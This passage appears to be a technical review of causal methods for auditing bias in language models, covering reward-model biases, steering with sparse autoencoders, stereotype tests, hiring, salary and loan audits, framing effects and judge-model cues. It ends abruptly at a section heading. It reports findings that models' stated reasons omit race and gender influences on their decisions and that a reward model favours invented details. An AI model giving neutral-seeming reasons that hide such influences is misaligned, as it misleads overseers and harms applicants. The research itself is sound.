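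One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, also shows why correlations can mislead. Its rewards correlate positively with length (0.27) on a broad benchmark, yet padding a correct maths answer lowers its reward. These results need not conflict, because they come from different kinds of prompts, but relying on the correlation alone would have led a developer towards the wrong fix. The maths comparison has a weakness, since only the padded answer was rewritten. Llama wrote both versions, which should limit differences in style, but rewriting the padded answer back to normal length would have given a better control.

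Fein and colleagues also measured how much length bias lowers accuracy when a reward model picks the best of 64 answers to a maths problem. Removing the direction that represents length from five reward models raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. The effect in this setting is small, but training on the reward could exploit the bias more fully than picking from a fixed list does.

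*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found larger and stranger biases in the same Skywork model by testing candidates proposed by a language model. The Skywork model often gave a higher reward to a response with extra spaces between words. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average (±0.51). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 93% preference for the version with invented details. Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgement, preferred that version in only 16% of pairs.

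An alternative to RATE is to rewrite the same original twice in parallel, once to have the attribute and once to lack it, and compare the results. Both rewrites start from the original, so the second doesn't have to recover content lost in the first. However, a rewriter told to remove an attribute that isn't there may return the text unchanged, typos included, and then the errors in the two versions no longer match.

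### Texts steered from inside the model

An instruction is not the only way to vary one attribute. Feldman and colleagues act on the numbers that a language model computes while it writes. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses those numbers as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Many of the features correspond to something recognizable, such as insults or references to Marxism. To strengthen a feature, the researchers add its direction w to the model's internal numbers a at every step:

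a′ = a + α · ‖a‖ · w

Here α sets the strength and ‖a‖ is the size of a. They then measure how much of the feature the finished text contains, using the average similarity between a′ and w. They call the treatment "high" for the top fifth of texts and "low" for the bottom fifth. The texts are intended for an experiment in which people read and respond to them.

In one example, a model replies as a city councillor to a resident who wants to ban leaf blowers. With the insult feature's α at 0, the reply supports the ban. At 0.2 it politely opposes the ban, and at 0.5 it sneers at the resident's "failed attempts at relevance". The position on the ban changes along with the tone, so comparing readers' reactions to the replies would mix the effects of the two.

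Adjusting for the raw embedding of each text makes overlap fail, because the embedding also encodes whether the text is insulting. Feldman and colleagues therefore *residualize* the embedding: they predict each number in it from the treatment and keep only the remainder. A simpler variant drops the direction along which the embeddings vary most, which tends to contain much of the information about the treatment.

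They tested this on 607,500 generated texts, with invented outcomes for which the true average effect was 5. The table gives the average size of the error for each model that wrote the texts:

| Model | Full embedding | Residualized | Main direction dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

The leaked information ruins the estimate, and removing it leaves an error of 20% to 32% of the true effect. These figures exclude features that responded poorly to steering. For the excluded features, residualizing still worked on texts by Gemma and Llama, but on texts by Qwen the average error was 379, which makes those estimates useless. Dropping the main direction instead kept Qwen's average error at 0.80.

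The simulation is an easier test of the method than real texts would be. When a treatment is either high or low, predicting a number from it gives each group's average. Subtracting that prediction makes the groups equal on average, which also erases the accidental differences that the adjustment was supposed to control for, such as the change of position on leaf blowers. The simulation could not reveal this problem because Feldman and colleagues computed the simulated outcomes from the residualized embeddings. They also prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where L is how sharply the outcome responds to off-target differences and δ is how far the groups still differ in them after adjustment. This bound cannot be calculated for a real experiment because nobody observes those differences separately from the rest of the text.

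### Checking a rewrite without the true counterfactual

Reber and colleagues accept that judging a rewrite is subjective, and they recommend reading samples and revising the instruction. Reading samples works well for checking that the attribute changed, but it is less reliable for noticing other changes.

Rewrites can be checked numerically by changing an attribute of each text, rewriting the result to change it back, and comparing the rewards with those of the originals. If only the attribute had changed, the two reward distributions would match. When Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment on a set of chatbot responses, the distribution shifted, which revealed off-target changes. A match would be weaker evidence that only the attribute had changed. The response about the criminal justice degree returned almost exactly to its original reward, from 0.107 to 0.109, although the version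 in between said something quite different. The check detects errors that accumulate over the two rewrites but misses those that the second rewrite reverses, which are the errors RATE fails to cancel.

Measuring how much text changed does not detect errors in rewritten pairs. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores edits by how much of the original they preserve, using the number of changes divided by the length of the longer text. Replacing "able" with "unable" would score very well, though it reverses the meaning. The study also scores an edit by whether it flips the model's prediction, which is reasonable for explaining a single decision. But keeping only the pairs that flip the prediction would inflate an estimate of the average effect, because it discards the texts on which the feature made no difference.

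A second language model can check the rewrites. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), Llama 3 70B compared original and rewritten transcripts on qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flagged invented figures. The study discarded every rewrite that did not receive the top grade. A filter like this would probably catch the false claim about the degree. But the judge was another copy of the model the study used elsewhere, and a model may miss the kinds of changes it tends to make. Discarding failed rewrites also changes the population, since it removes the texts that are hardest to rewrite.

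Using unrelated rewriters protects better against shared habits. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and looked for biases that appeared with more than one of them. But if three rewriters all add a compliment when they add the director's name, their agreement does not prove anything about the effect of the name itself.

Testing both directions separately helps with a different error, which arises when the rewriter improves every text it changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to explain why one response scored higher than another. It then adds the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. A rewriter that improves every text makes the first test too easy to pass and the second too hard, so an explanation that passes both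 is more credible. GPT-4o's explanations of FsfairX's scores passed the first test 46% of the time and both tests 36% of the time.

A researcher can also measure the common error directly by asking for a rewrite that leaves the attribute unchanged. This is the placebo edit that Yang and colleagues recommend, but with the change in average score as the outcome instead of the flip rate. In the film reviews, it would measure the 0.04 that tidying adds but miss the 0.03 from the compliment, which appears only when the rewriter inserts a name. To find that error, a researcher has to list what else might change along with the attribute, label both versions for it, and check whether the labels differ.

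## Measured effects of social identity on prompted models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, tested whether stereotypes make models misread a text. In one of their stories, a neighbour with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has to calm another, who has wavy hair, before a coffee table gets broken. The model must say who reacted violently. This version contradicts a stereotype about people with PTSD. The pro-stereotype version swaps the two descriptions, and a neutral version gives both people the same description. Every version states who did what, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the stereotype, and any effect of the stereotype on the model's errors is bias.

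The study requires a valid edit to clearly produce the intended version (effectiveness), change nothing else that could cause errors (precision), and alter about the same amount of text in each version (consistency). Filling slots in handwritten templates largely meets these criteria when the edit swaps the two descriptions. The neutral version is a weaker comparison, because giving both people the same description also removes a detail that tells them apart.

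The individual effect of a stereotype is the difference in errors between two versions of a story. Let b be the number of stories the model misreads only in the anti-stereotype version, c the number it misreads only in the pro-stereotype version, and n the total. The average effect is (b − c)/n. Zhang and colleagues instead report the statistic from McNemar's test with a sign attached:

X = (b − c)² / (b + c)

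X measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Among 1,000 stories, X is 10 both when b = 30 and c = 10, which gives an average effect of 2 percentage points, and when b = 10 and c = 0, which gives 1 point. The formula for the individual effect implies the opposite sign from the one in the results table.

All seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and several with 3 to 9 billion parameters, made the most errors on anti-stereotype stories and the fewest on pro-stereotype ones. The difference was significant in 32 of 35 combinations of model and stereotype type. GPT-4o-mini misread fewer than 6% of the stories in each version, so its average effect must be below 6 percentage points. It showed almost no effect for age or gender but a clear one for disability.

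The effect appeared in errors where the model chose the other person in the conflict, but not in those where it chose a bystander. That fits the stereotype explanation, but bystanders have little to do with the story, so models may choose them too rarely for a test to detect an effect.

### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical patient notes. They asked two small models from 2024, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, whether each note contained signs of a condition, or whether a patient in a short scenario should get pain medication. They measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The last column below converts the difference in log-odds between Black and white patients into the probability of "yes" for a Black patient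 when the same model gives a white patient 50%.

| Task | Model | Cases | Gap, Black minus white | Probability for a Black patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | +0.15 | 54% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 229 | +0.18 | 54% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | +0.51 | 62% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 100 | +0.17 | 54% |
| Pain medication | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | 45% |

All five gaps were significant at the 5% level in paired t-tests, which compare the mean difference within cases to its standard error. The pain results are the easiest to interpret, because every patient in those scenarios should get medication. The smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients. Fibroids are more common among Black women, so a doctor whose notes contain little information might reasonably consider race. Ahsan and Wallace nevertheless set the target at zero,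 because the task is to find evidence about the individual patient.

They then tried to remove the effect by setting race-related features to zero in a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Feldman and colleagues used to steer texts. They zeroed seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five tasks. It fell by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of the original gap, and by 0.03 for hypertension, about a sixth. Adding the sentence "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" reduced the gap in four tasks. For cocaine abuse, it reversed the gap, making "yes" more likely for white patients.

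Switching off a feature worked better when the model had to invent a patient. The smaller model made 88% of its invented cocaine users Black. An instruction against stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature most closely tied to Black identity reduced it to 46%. The larger model made 99% of its invented fibroid patients Black, compared with 84% with the instruction and 73% with the feature switched off.

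In another test, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened that feature while the models read hospital notes. The share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features tied to white identity changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The first feature also responds to cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds, so strengthening it may convey much more than that the patient is Black, and the paper's description of this as changing only the patient's race is too strong. The edited notes give smaller but more credible estimates of the effect of race.

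### Where in the model the effect is carried

The results on clinical notes may be weak because no small set of internal features produces the effect. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for individual neurons that encode stereotypes in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. The study ranked neurons by how much more active they were on stereotyped sentences than on others, then switched off the top 100 of each of three types, one at a time. According to the paper's text, switching off a single neuron never reduced the likelihood of stereotyped completions by more than 2.38%, though the largest reduction in the results table is 0.71%. The average reduction was 0.03% or less, and 41% to 51% of the neurons made stereotyped completions more likely when switched off.

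The ranking may have picked poor candidates because it uses ratios of activity, which become very large when the denominator is close to zero. The highest ratio was over 700,000. In a second experiment, D'Souza chose neurons in a better way, by training a classifier to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences using the model's internal activity. Removing about 5% of the neurons reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. But switching off the most important of these neurons in the model itself also barely changed its preference for stereotypes, from 55.97% to 55.85% of sentence pairs, where 50% means no preference. Neurons that a classifier depends on can therefore have little effect on the model's preference.

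D'Souza concludes that many neurons carry the same information, so the others can compensate when a few are removed. If either of two components is enough to produce "he" after "doctor", only removing both changes the answer. Testing components one at a time therefore cannot show that a model has no bias or that its bias cannot be removed.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the values of attention heads, the components that move information between words, with values from a prompt in which the pronoun had the opposite gender. They measured how much this raised the ratio of the probability of an anti-stereotyped continuation to that of a stereotyped one. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the 40% of heads with the largest individual effects raised the ratio by 42%, while replacing the same number of heads chosen for their joint effect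 raised it by 275%. In GPT-2 Small, the two methods gave almost the same result (11.4% and 11.9%), so the importance of interactions between heads depends on the model.

In an earlier study, *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, Prakash and Lee (2024) changed several early layers together. When a model read a profession such as "wrestler", they replaced its internal values with those for a profession with the opposite gender stereotype, such as "nanny". Doing this in five layers reversed the preference between "he" and "she" in 75% of samples for Llama-3-8B and 73% for Mistral-7B. Replacing values is a stronger intervention than switching neurons off, because it adds the opposite information as well as removing the original. It might also have changed which profession the model represented, but most of the continuations the researchers checked still fitted the original profession.

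### Names on job applications

Hiring audits usually follow Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, with a model in place of the employer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. The models answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview, at temperature zero and, where possible, without written reasoning.

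GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding names (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results are not significant after correction for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race (0.14 points towards Black-sounding names) or gender (0.11 points towards men).

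Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias caused it. The study gives good evidence that there is no gap in favour of White-sounding names after 2023, but it includes only one model from the earlier generation and does not test the cause. The intervals account for similarities between profiles sent to the same job but not for the choice of names, so a different list of names could move the estimates outside them.

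The average gap can be small even when many individual decisions change. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one, for a net gap of 3.01 points. Random sampling explains little of this at temperature zero, but swapping one White-sounding name for another might also change many answers, so that swap would be a useful placebo edit.

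The prompts in that audit were brief. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real CVs from IT workers and added details to the prompts that an employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When they added a description of Meta from its careers page, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and, usually by less, women over men.

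Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the gaps. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap with Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction that works in one prompt may therefore fail in another, so developers have to test it in the prompt that users will run.

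Karvonen and Marks had more success with an edit to the model's internal numbers. They computed the average difference between a model's numbers for the two groups, which gives a direction u in its internal space. At every word and in every layer, they then shifted the numbers v to the midpoint m between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − m) u

INLP sets this component to zero instead, and a similar step badly damaged the Gemma 3 models. Moving the component to the midpoint reduced the gaps in four open-weight models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also reduced bias when the CV indicated race through an affiliation with a historically Black college rather than a name. Its success fits the idea that the effect is spread over many neurons but lies along a common direction. Ahsan and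 Wallace's edit may have failed because it covered only a few features and one to five layers, but they also used different models and tasks.

### Separating the name from the wording

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same but changed the name, title, pronouns and some of the descriptions. For example, a man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman "empathetic" and a "people manager". Five models estimated salaries, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men.

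This gap combines two treatments. To separate them, the researchers crossed names and descriptions on 300 of the CVs, so that some male names came with the female descriptions and vice versa. The table shows how much each change from female to male raised the salary, as a percentage:

| Model | Name, title and pronouns (recruiter) | Descriptions (recruiter) | Name, title and pronouns (expert) | Descriptions (expert) |
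|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | +1.03 | −0.19 | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 | +2.85 |

The descriptions had a significant effect in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in only four: DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral as recruiter, and Llama as expert. For GPT-4o-mini as recruiter, the effect of a male name was −$329 (95% interval −$690 to +$20), so its preference for the male versions came from the descriptions. It is less clear whether the effect of the descriptions is bias, because a "technical lead" may do different work from a "people manager", and an employer could have a legitimate reason to pay them differently.

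The expert role did not reliably remove the effect of the name. The estimated effect fell for DeepSeek and Mistral but rose for Llama. Telling the models to base the salary on the name alone, while still showing them the whole CV, widened the overall gap in eight of the ten combinations.

Some audits compare named CVs with a version that has no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a name of either gender than with no name, and one Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with a name of either gender. Both results are effects of having a name, so estimating an effect of gender requires comparing the male and female versions with each other.

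### Loan applications

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave models a single sentence about a "Black" or "white" man who wanted a loan, followed by his credit score. Mistral-7B recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants with scores below about 600, but it was more confident that they should get the loan. An auditor would therefore conclude that the model disfavours Black applicants if they measured interest rates, but that it favours them if they measured approvals. The gap in interest rates mostly disappeared above a score of 650, so its average depends on which scores the researcher includes. Across several open-weight models, adding a correction to the models' internal numbers reduced the gaps by a third on average and 70% at best.

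Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, used real mortgage applications and never mentioned the applicant's race. They took 8,373 applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. They chose neighbourhoods with similar relative incomes, so most of the change was in the minority share. Because all the original applications came from minority neighbourhoods, the study estimates an effect on the treated (ATT). It also covers only applications that lenders had turned down, and the effect on stronger applications could differ.

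Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the edited ones. A version of Llama trained for finance had significant gaps in 13 combinations, Qwen2.5-7B in 11, and Mistral-7B in only two, where the gaps were 1.3 and 2.3 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names in Gao and colleagues' audit, so a model may favour a group in one task and disfavour it in another.

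Mistral's decisions were nearly equal, but when it denied both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of the 15 combinations. Applicants use these reasons to decide what to fix before reapplying, so a longer list can burden them even when the decision is the same.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried instructing the models to make fair decisions, to ignore the neighbourhood, or to act as an examiner of fair lending. None of the three instructions reduced the gaps consistently, and some made them larger. Across the models, the instructions increased the gap in how often the stated reason was "Other", the hardest reason for an applicant to contest.

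### Effects that the stated reasons omit

If models named the features that influenced them, auditors could read their explanations instead of editing inputs. Matton and colleagues provide a way to test whether models do this by comparing two effects for each concept. They estimate its causal effect from edited questions, and define its *explanation-implied effect* as the probability that the model's explanation says the concept influenced its answer, averaged over the original and edited questions. The explanations are faithful if the two sets of effects match, so that the model often cites concepts with large causal effects and seldom cites those with none.

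Race and gender can affect a model's decision even when its explanation implies that they had no effect. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. Nor did they find any in the justifications from three other models that showed a gap. Ahsan and Wallace found no race-related words in the reasoning when they strengthened the feature tied to Black identity. A model can give a neutral reason for rejecting almost any candidate, so reading one explanation at a time is a poor way to detect this kind of bias.

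### Why the estimates disagree in sign

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models, as with the two sizes of Gemma. But the same model can also show effects of opposite sign, depending on how the audit is designed.

A prompt's wording changes which other factors influence the model's output. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of a hiring prompt. An audit with a single prompt estimates the effect for that prompt, and its confidence interval does not account for variation between prompts.

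The average effect also depends on the **outcome** measured, as the interest rates and approvals from Mistral-7B show. Even a change of scale can reverse its sign. Suppose a name lowers the log-odds of an interview by 0.20 for candidates whose chance is 50%, and raises it by 0.60 for those whose chance is 95%. If the two groups are equally large, the average effect is +0.20 in log-odds. As probabilities, the changes are −5.0 and +2.2 points, so the average effect is −1.4 points. An employer who wants to know how many people would lose an interview needs the average change in probability.

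In the same example, the average effect depends on the population of prompts. A test set with mostly strong candidates would give a positive effect on both scales, and one with mostly borderline candidates would give a negative effect. Karvonen and Marks's instruction to accept only the top 10% may work partly by turning clear acceptances into borderline cases.

**Names** can signal class, age and education as well as race. Suppose a model favours Black applicants by 2 points but penalises names it associates with poverty by 3. The measured gap would be −1 point with Black-sounding names that also suggest poverty, and +2 with names matched for class. Other identity cues also carry extra information. A college can signal prestige as well as race, and "Mrs." indicates marital status. Using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed the salary gap for GPT-3.5 by about $500. Models may also miss the intended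 signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in their CVs, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White versions in only 8% of cases.

Using many names helps average out the peculiarities of each. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives the men and women in each racial group the same surnames so that surnames don't affect comparisons by gender. If one list of names suggests a different class from another overall, that difference remains. To remove it, a researcher has to measure what class and age each name suggests and compare names that match on both.

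## Measured effects of opinions, framing and style in the prompt

When a user says something before asking a question, the model's answer may change because of what the user said, or only because the conversation contains another message. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) separates the two effects by giving models each question three times: with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message that displays a cognitive bias.

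### Biased messages before a decision

The scenarios cover nine biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Each scenario has a control version and a version meant to trigger the bias, and the model answers both. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the distances of the two answers from reference values, the bias score is

m = k · (|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|) / max(|Δ₁|, |Δ₂|)

where k is 1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as biased. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. A language model wrote 24,300 biased messages, 300 for each of the 81 pairings of a bias in the message with a bias in the scenario, and a panel of three models checked them. The table shows how the messages changed the average size of the score, ignoring its sign, in eight models from 2024:

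| Model | Adding a neutral message | Replacing it with a biased one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| Phi-4 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| GPT-4o | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

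Weerasekara and colleagues stress that biased messages increased bias in six of the eight models. But in five of those six, a neutral message increased it more, so the biased content, if anything, lowered the score. Without the neutral condition, the increase in those five models would have looked like an effect of the biased content.

Ignoring the sign makes these figures hard to interpret. A shift from −0.2 to +0.2 counts as no change, and a model that becomes more erratic, with larger scores in both directions, counts as more biased. The paper's appendix also describes a different score, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1, so it is unclear which score the results use.

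The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or how much it will cost, is the exception to the pattern. It is the only target bias that biased messages increased in all eight models. To confirm this, the researchers applied three methods that social scientists use when treatments are not randomly assigned.

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment. Here the starting point is the score with no message, which is the same for both groups and cancels:

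(|m_biased| − |m_none|) − (|m_neutral| − |m_none|) = |m_biased| − |m_neutral|

This leaves only the difference between the biased and neutral conditions. The researchers don't need to assume parallel trends, because they ran the neutral version of every scenario and observed the result.

*Propensity score matching* pairs treated units with untreated ones that were about equally likely to receive the treatment, given their recorded characteristics. Matching biased messages with neutral ones could have helped separate the effect of bias from that of style, because biased messages may also be longer or more assertive, and these differences remain even when the experimenter sets the treatment. Weerasekara and colleagues instead matched messages that show the same bias as the scenario with messages that show a different one. They found no difference in any model, so a message that shows anchoring,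 for example, does not make a model more prone to anchoring than a message that shows another bias. They also conclude that style does not explain their results, but this does not follow, because both groups of messages were biased.

*Synthetic control* is a method for cases with a single treated unit. Economists used it to estimate the effect of California's tobacco programme, building a stand-in for California from a weighted average of other states. In this study, the treated unit is the set of planning scenarios that follow a message showing the planning fallacy, and the stand-in is built from the same scenarios after messages showing the other eight biases. The researchers then repeated the calculation with each of those eight biases in place of the planning fallacy. The gap between the treated unit and its stand-in was largest for the planning fallacy in seven of eight models according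 to the results section, but in all eight according to the discussion.

The reported p-value is 0.000, but it cannot be below 0.11, because the real candidate would rank first among the nine by chance one time in nine. Agreement between models is more persuasive than any single test, though the models were all given the same messages and could all be affected by the same quirk in them.

The difference between the biased and neutral conditions is already the causal effect of swapping one message for the other, so the observational methods add little here. It is still unclear which property of the message matters. Testing neutral messages with the same length and tone would be a better way to find out than using another estimator.

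### The same choice worded as a gain or a loss

*FramingQA* (2026) defines a framing effect as a change in the answer when the evidence, and the fact it determines, stay fixed. The framing then has no effect on the label, so its whole effect on the prediction is bias. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one prompt and in 68.8% of 1,640 responses to a logically equivalent one. The paper calls the study observational, which is true of its comparison of models with different alignment training. But the researchers set the wording themselves, so the 64.5-point difference is a causal effect, though only of this pair of prompts.

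In other models, researchers can detect a framing effect only by looking at the probabilities the models give as well as their choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev the classic problem in which people prefer a certain outcome to a gamble when the options are worded as gains, but prefer the gamble when they are worded as losses. Changing the wording from gains to losses reduced the share choosing the certain option from 72% to 22% among people, but only from 100% to 97% for Jev. In an edited version of the problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, but the probability it gave for the risky option was 10.7 percentage points lower with the loss wording, the opposite of the human pattern. The difference was 14.2 points when the certain option came first and 7.1 when it came second, so testing only one order would have given a misleading figure.

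The order of items may matter less than their wording. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) estimates that the framing of sources affected Gemma 4 about four times as strongly as their position did (1.05 against 0.27). A comparison that should show no effect gave 0.01.

Models' training data also includes descriptions of these experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option under both wordings, and a framing effect appeared only when the prompt named it. The effect was larger on new content than on the textbook problem, so the model was doing more than repeating a known statistic. It may have been producing the result expected of such an experiment, in which case the effect is little evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

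Giving models more information does not reliably remove the framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open cards with further details before deciding. The gap between the gain and loss wordings shrank in most models, but it was reliably within 10 points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. Even the smaller gaps are hard to interpret, because most of the details counted against the gamble, and a model that picks the safe option under either wording has little room to show a framing effect. The six models answered without written reasoning, and the study cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

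### Cues shown to a model that grades answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge, to score the answers of other models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested whether seven cues affect the scores when the content of an answer stays the same. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made two versions of each answer for every cue, one meant to raise the score and one meant to lower it. Four of the cues are short notes that a template adds to an unchanged answer. For verbosity, authority and sentiment, a language model rewords the answer or inserts citations. The table gives the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 1 to 10, from a baseline of 5.84:

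| Cue | Meant to raise the score | Change | Meant to lower the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shortened wording | −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | Note that most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Note that most disliked it | −1.56 |
| Authority | An invented citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
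| Sentiment | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| Refinement | Note that experts revised it | +0.77 | Note that nobody reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Diversity | Note that an "LGBTQ+ advocate" wrote it | −0.19 | Note that a "known extremist" wrote it | −0.94 |

The negative cues lowered scores from all seven judges, by 0.36 points on average for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. The positive cues raised scores by an average of 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding two cues that lowered them. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges lower scores for negative cues more readily than they raise them for positive ones.

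Judges may also give lower scores when some notes are present, whatever their content. Even praise from reviewers lowered the score by 0.46. Subtracting the score under one version of a note from the score under the other removes any such common effect. The difference is 1.10 points for the reviewers' opinion and 1.34 for whether the answer was revised, so refinement, not bandwagon, has the largest effect. A placebo note, such as one giving the day the answer was saved, would measure the common effect directly.

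To check that the cues do not change quality, the researchers asked computer science students to compare answers with and without them, on a scale where 3 means equally good. For the six cues they checked, average ratings of overall quality were between 2.94 and 2.99. This is good evidence that the answers were equivalent, but weaker evidence that a judge should ignore the notes, because the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer had not changed, while a judge is given only one version. The paper's prompt templates also omit the question, although the formal description includes it, and a judge that cannot tell whether an answer is correct has some reason to use earlier reviewers' opinions.

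Xu and colleagues then looked for the cues' effects inside three open-weight judges. They took cases in which a cue had moved the score by at least two points, and computed a direction v that summarizes how the judge's internal numbers h had changed. Adding or subtracting this direction in one layer,

h′ = h + α · v

should then lower the scores of clean answers or restore those of answers with a negative cue. In Llama-3.1-8B it did both. Subtraction closed 62% of the gap between the two sets of scores for authority, 61% for bandwagon and 52% for refinement. Rewriting the text to counter the cue closed only 9% to 15%, but that is a weak comparison, since deleting a note restores the original prompt and with it the original score.

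Adding the directions to clean answers shifted scores by 0.85 to 3.43 points, while random directions of the same strength shifted them by 0.14 to 0.31. A direction fitted to a different cue had 40% to 50% of the effect of the matching direction, so these directions probably capture, in part, a general tendency to give lower scores. The bandwagon direction lowered scores by more than twice as much as the note itself did. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can change a score, but not how much of a cue's usual effect passes through it.

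### A user's opinion inside the model

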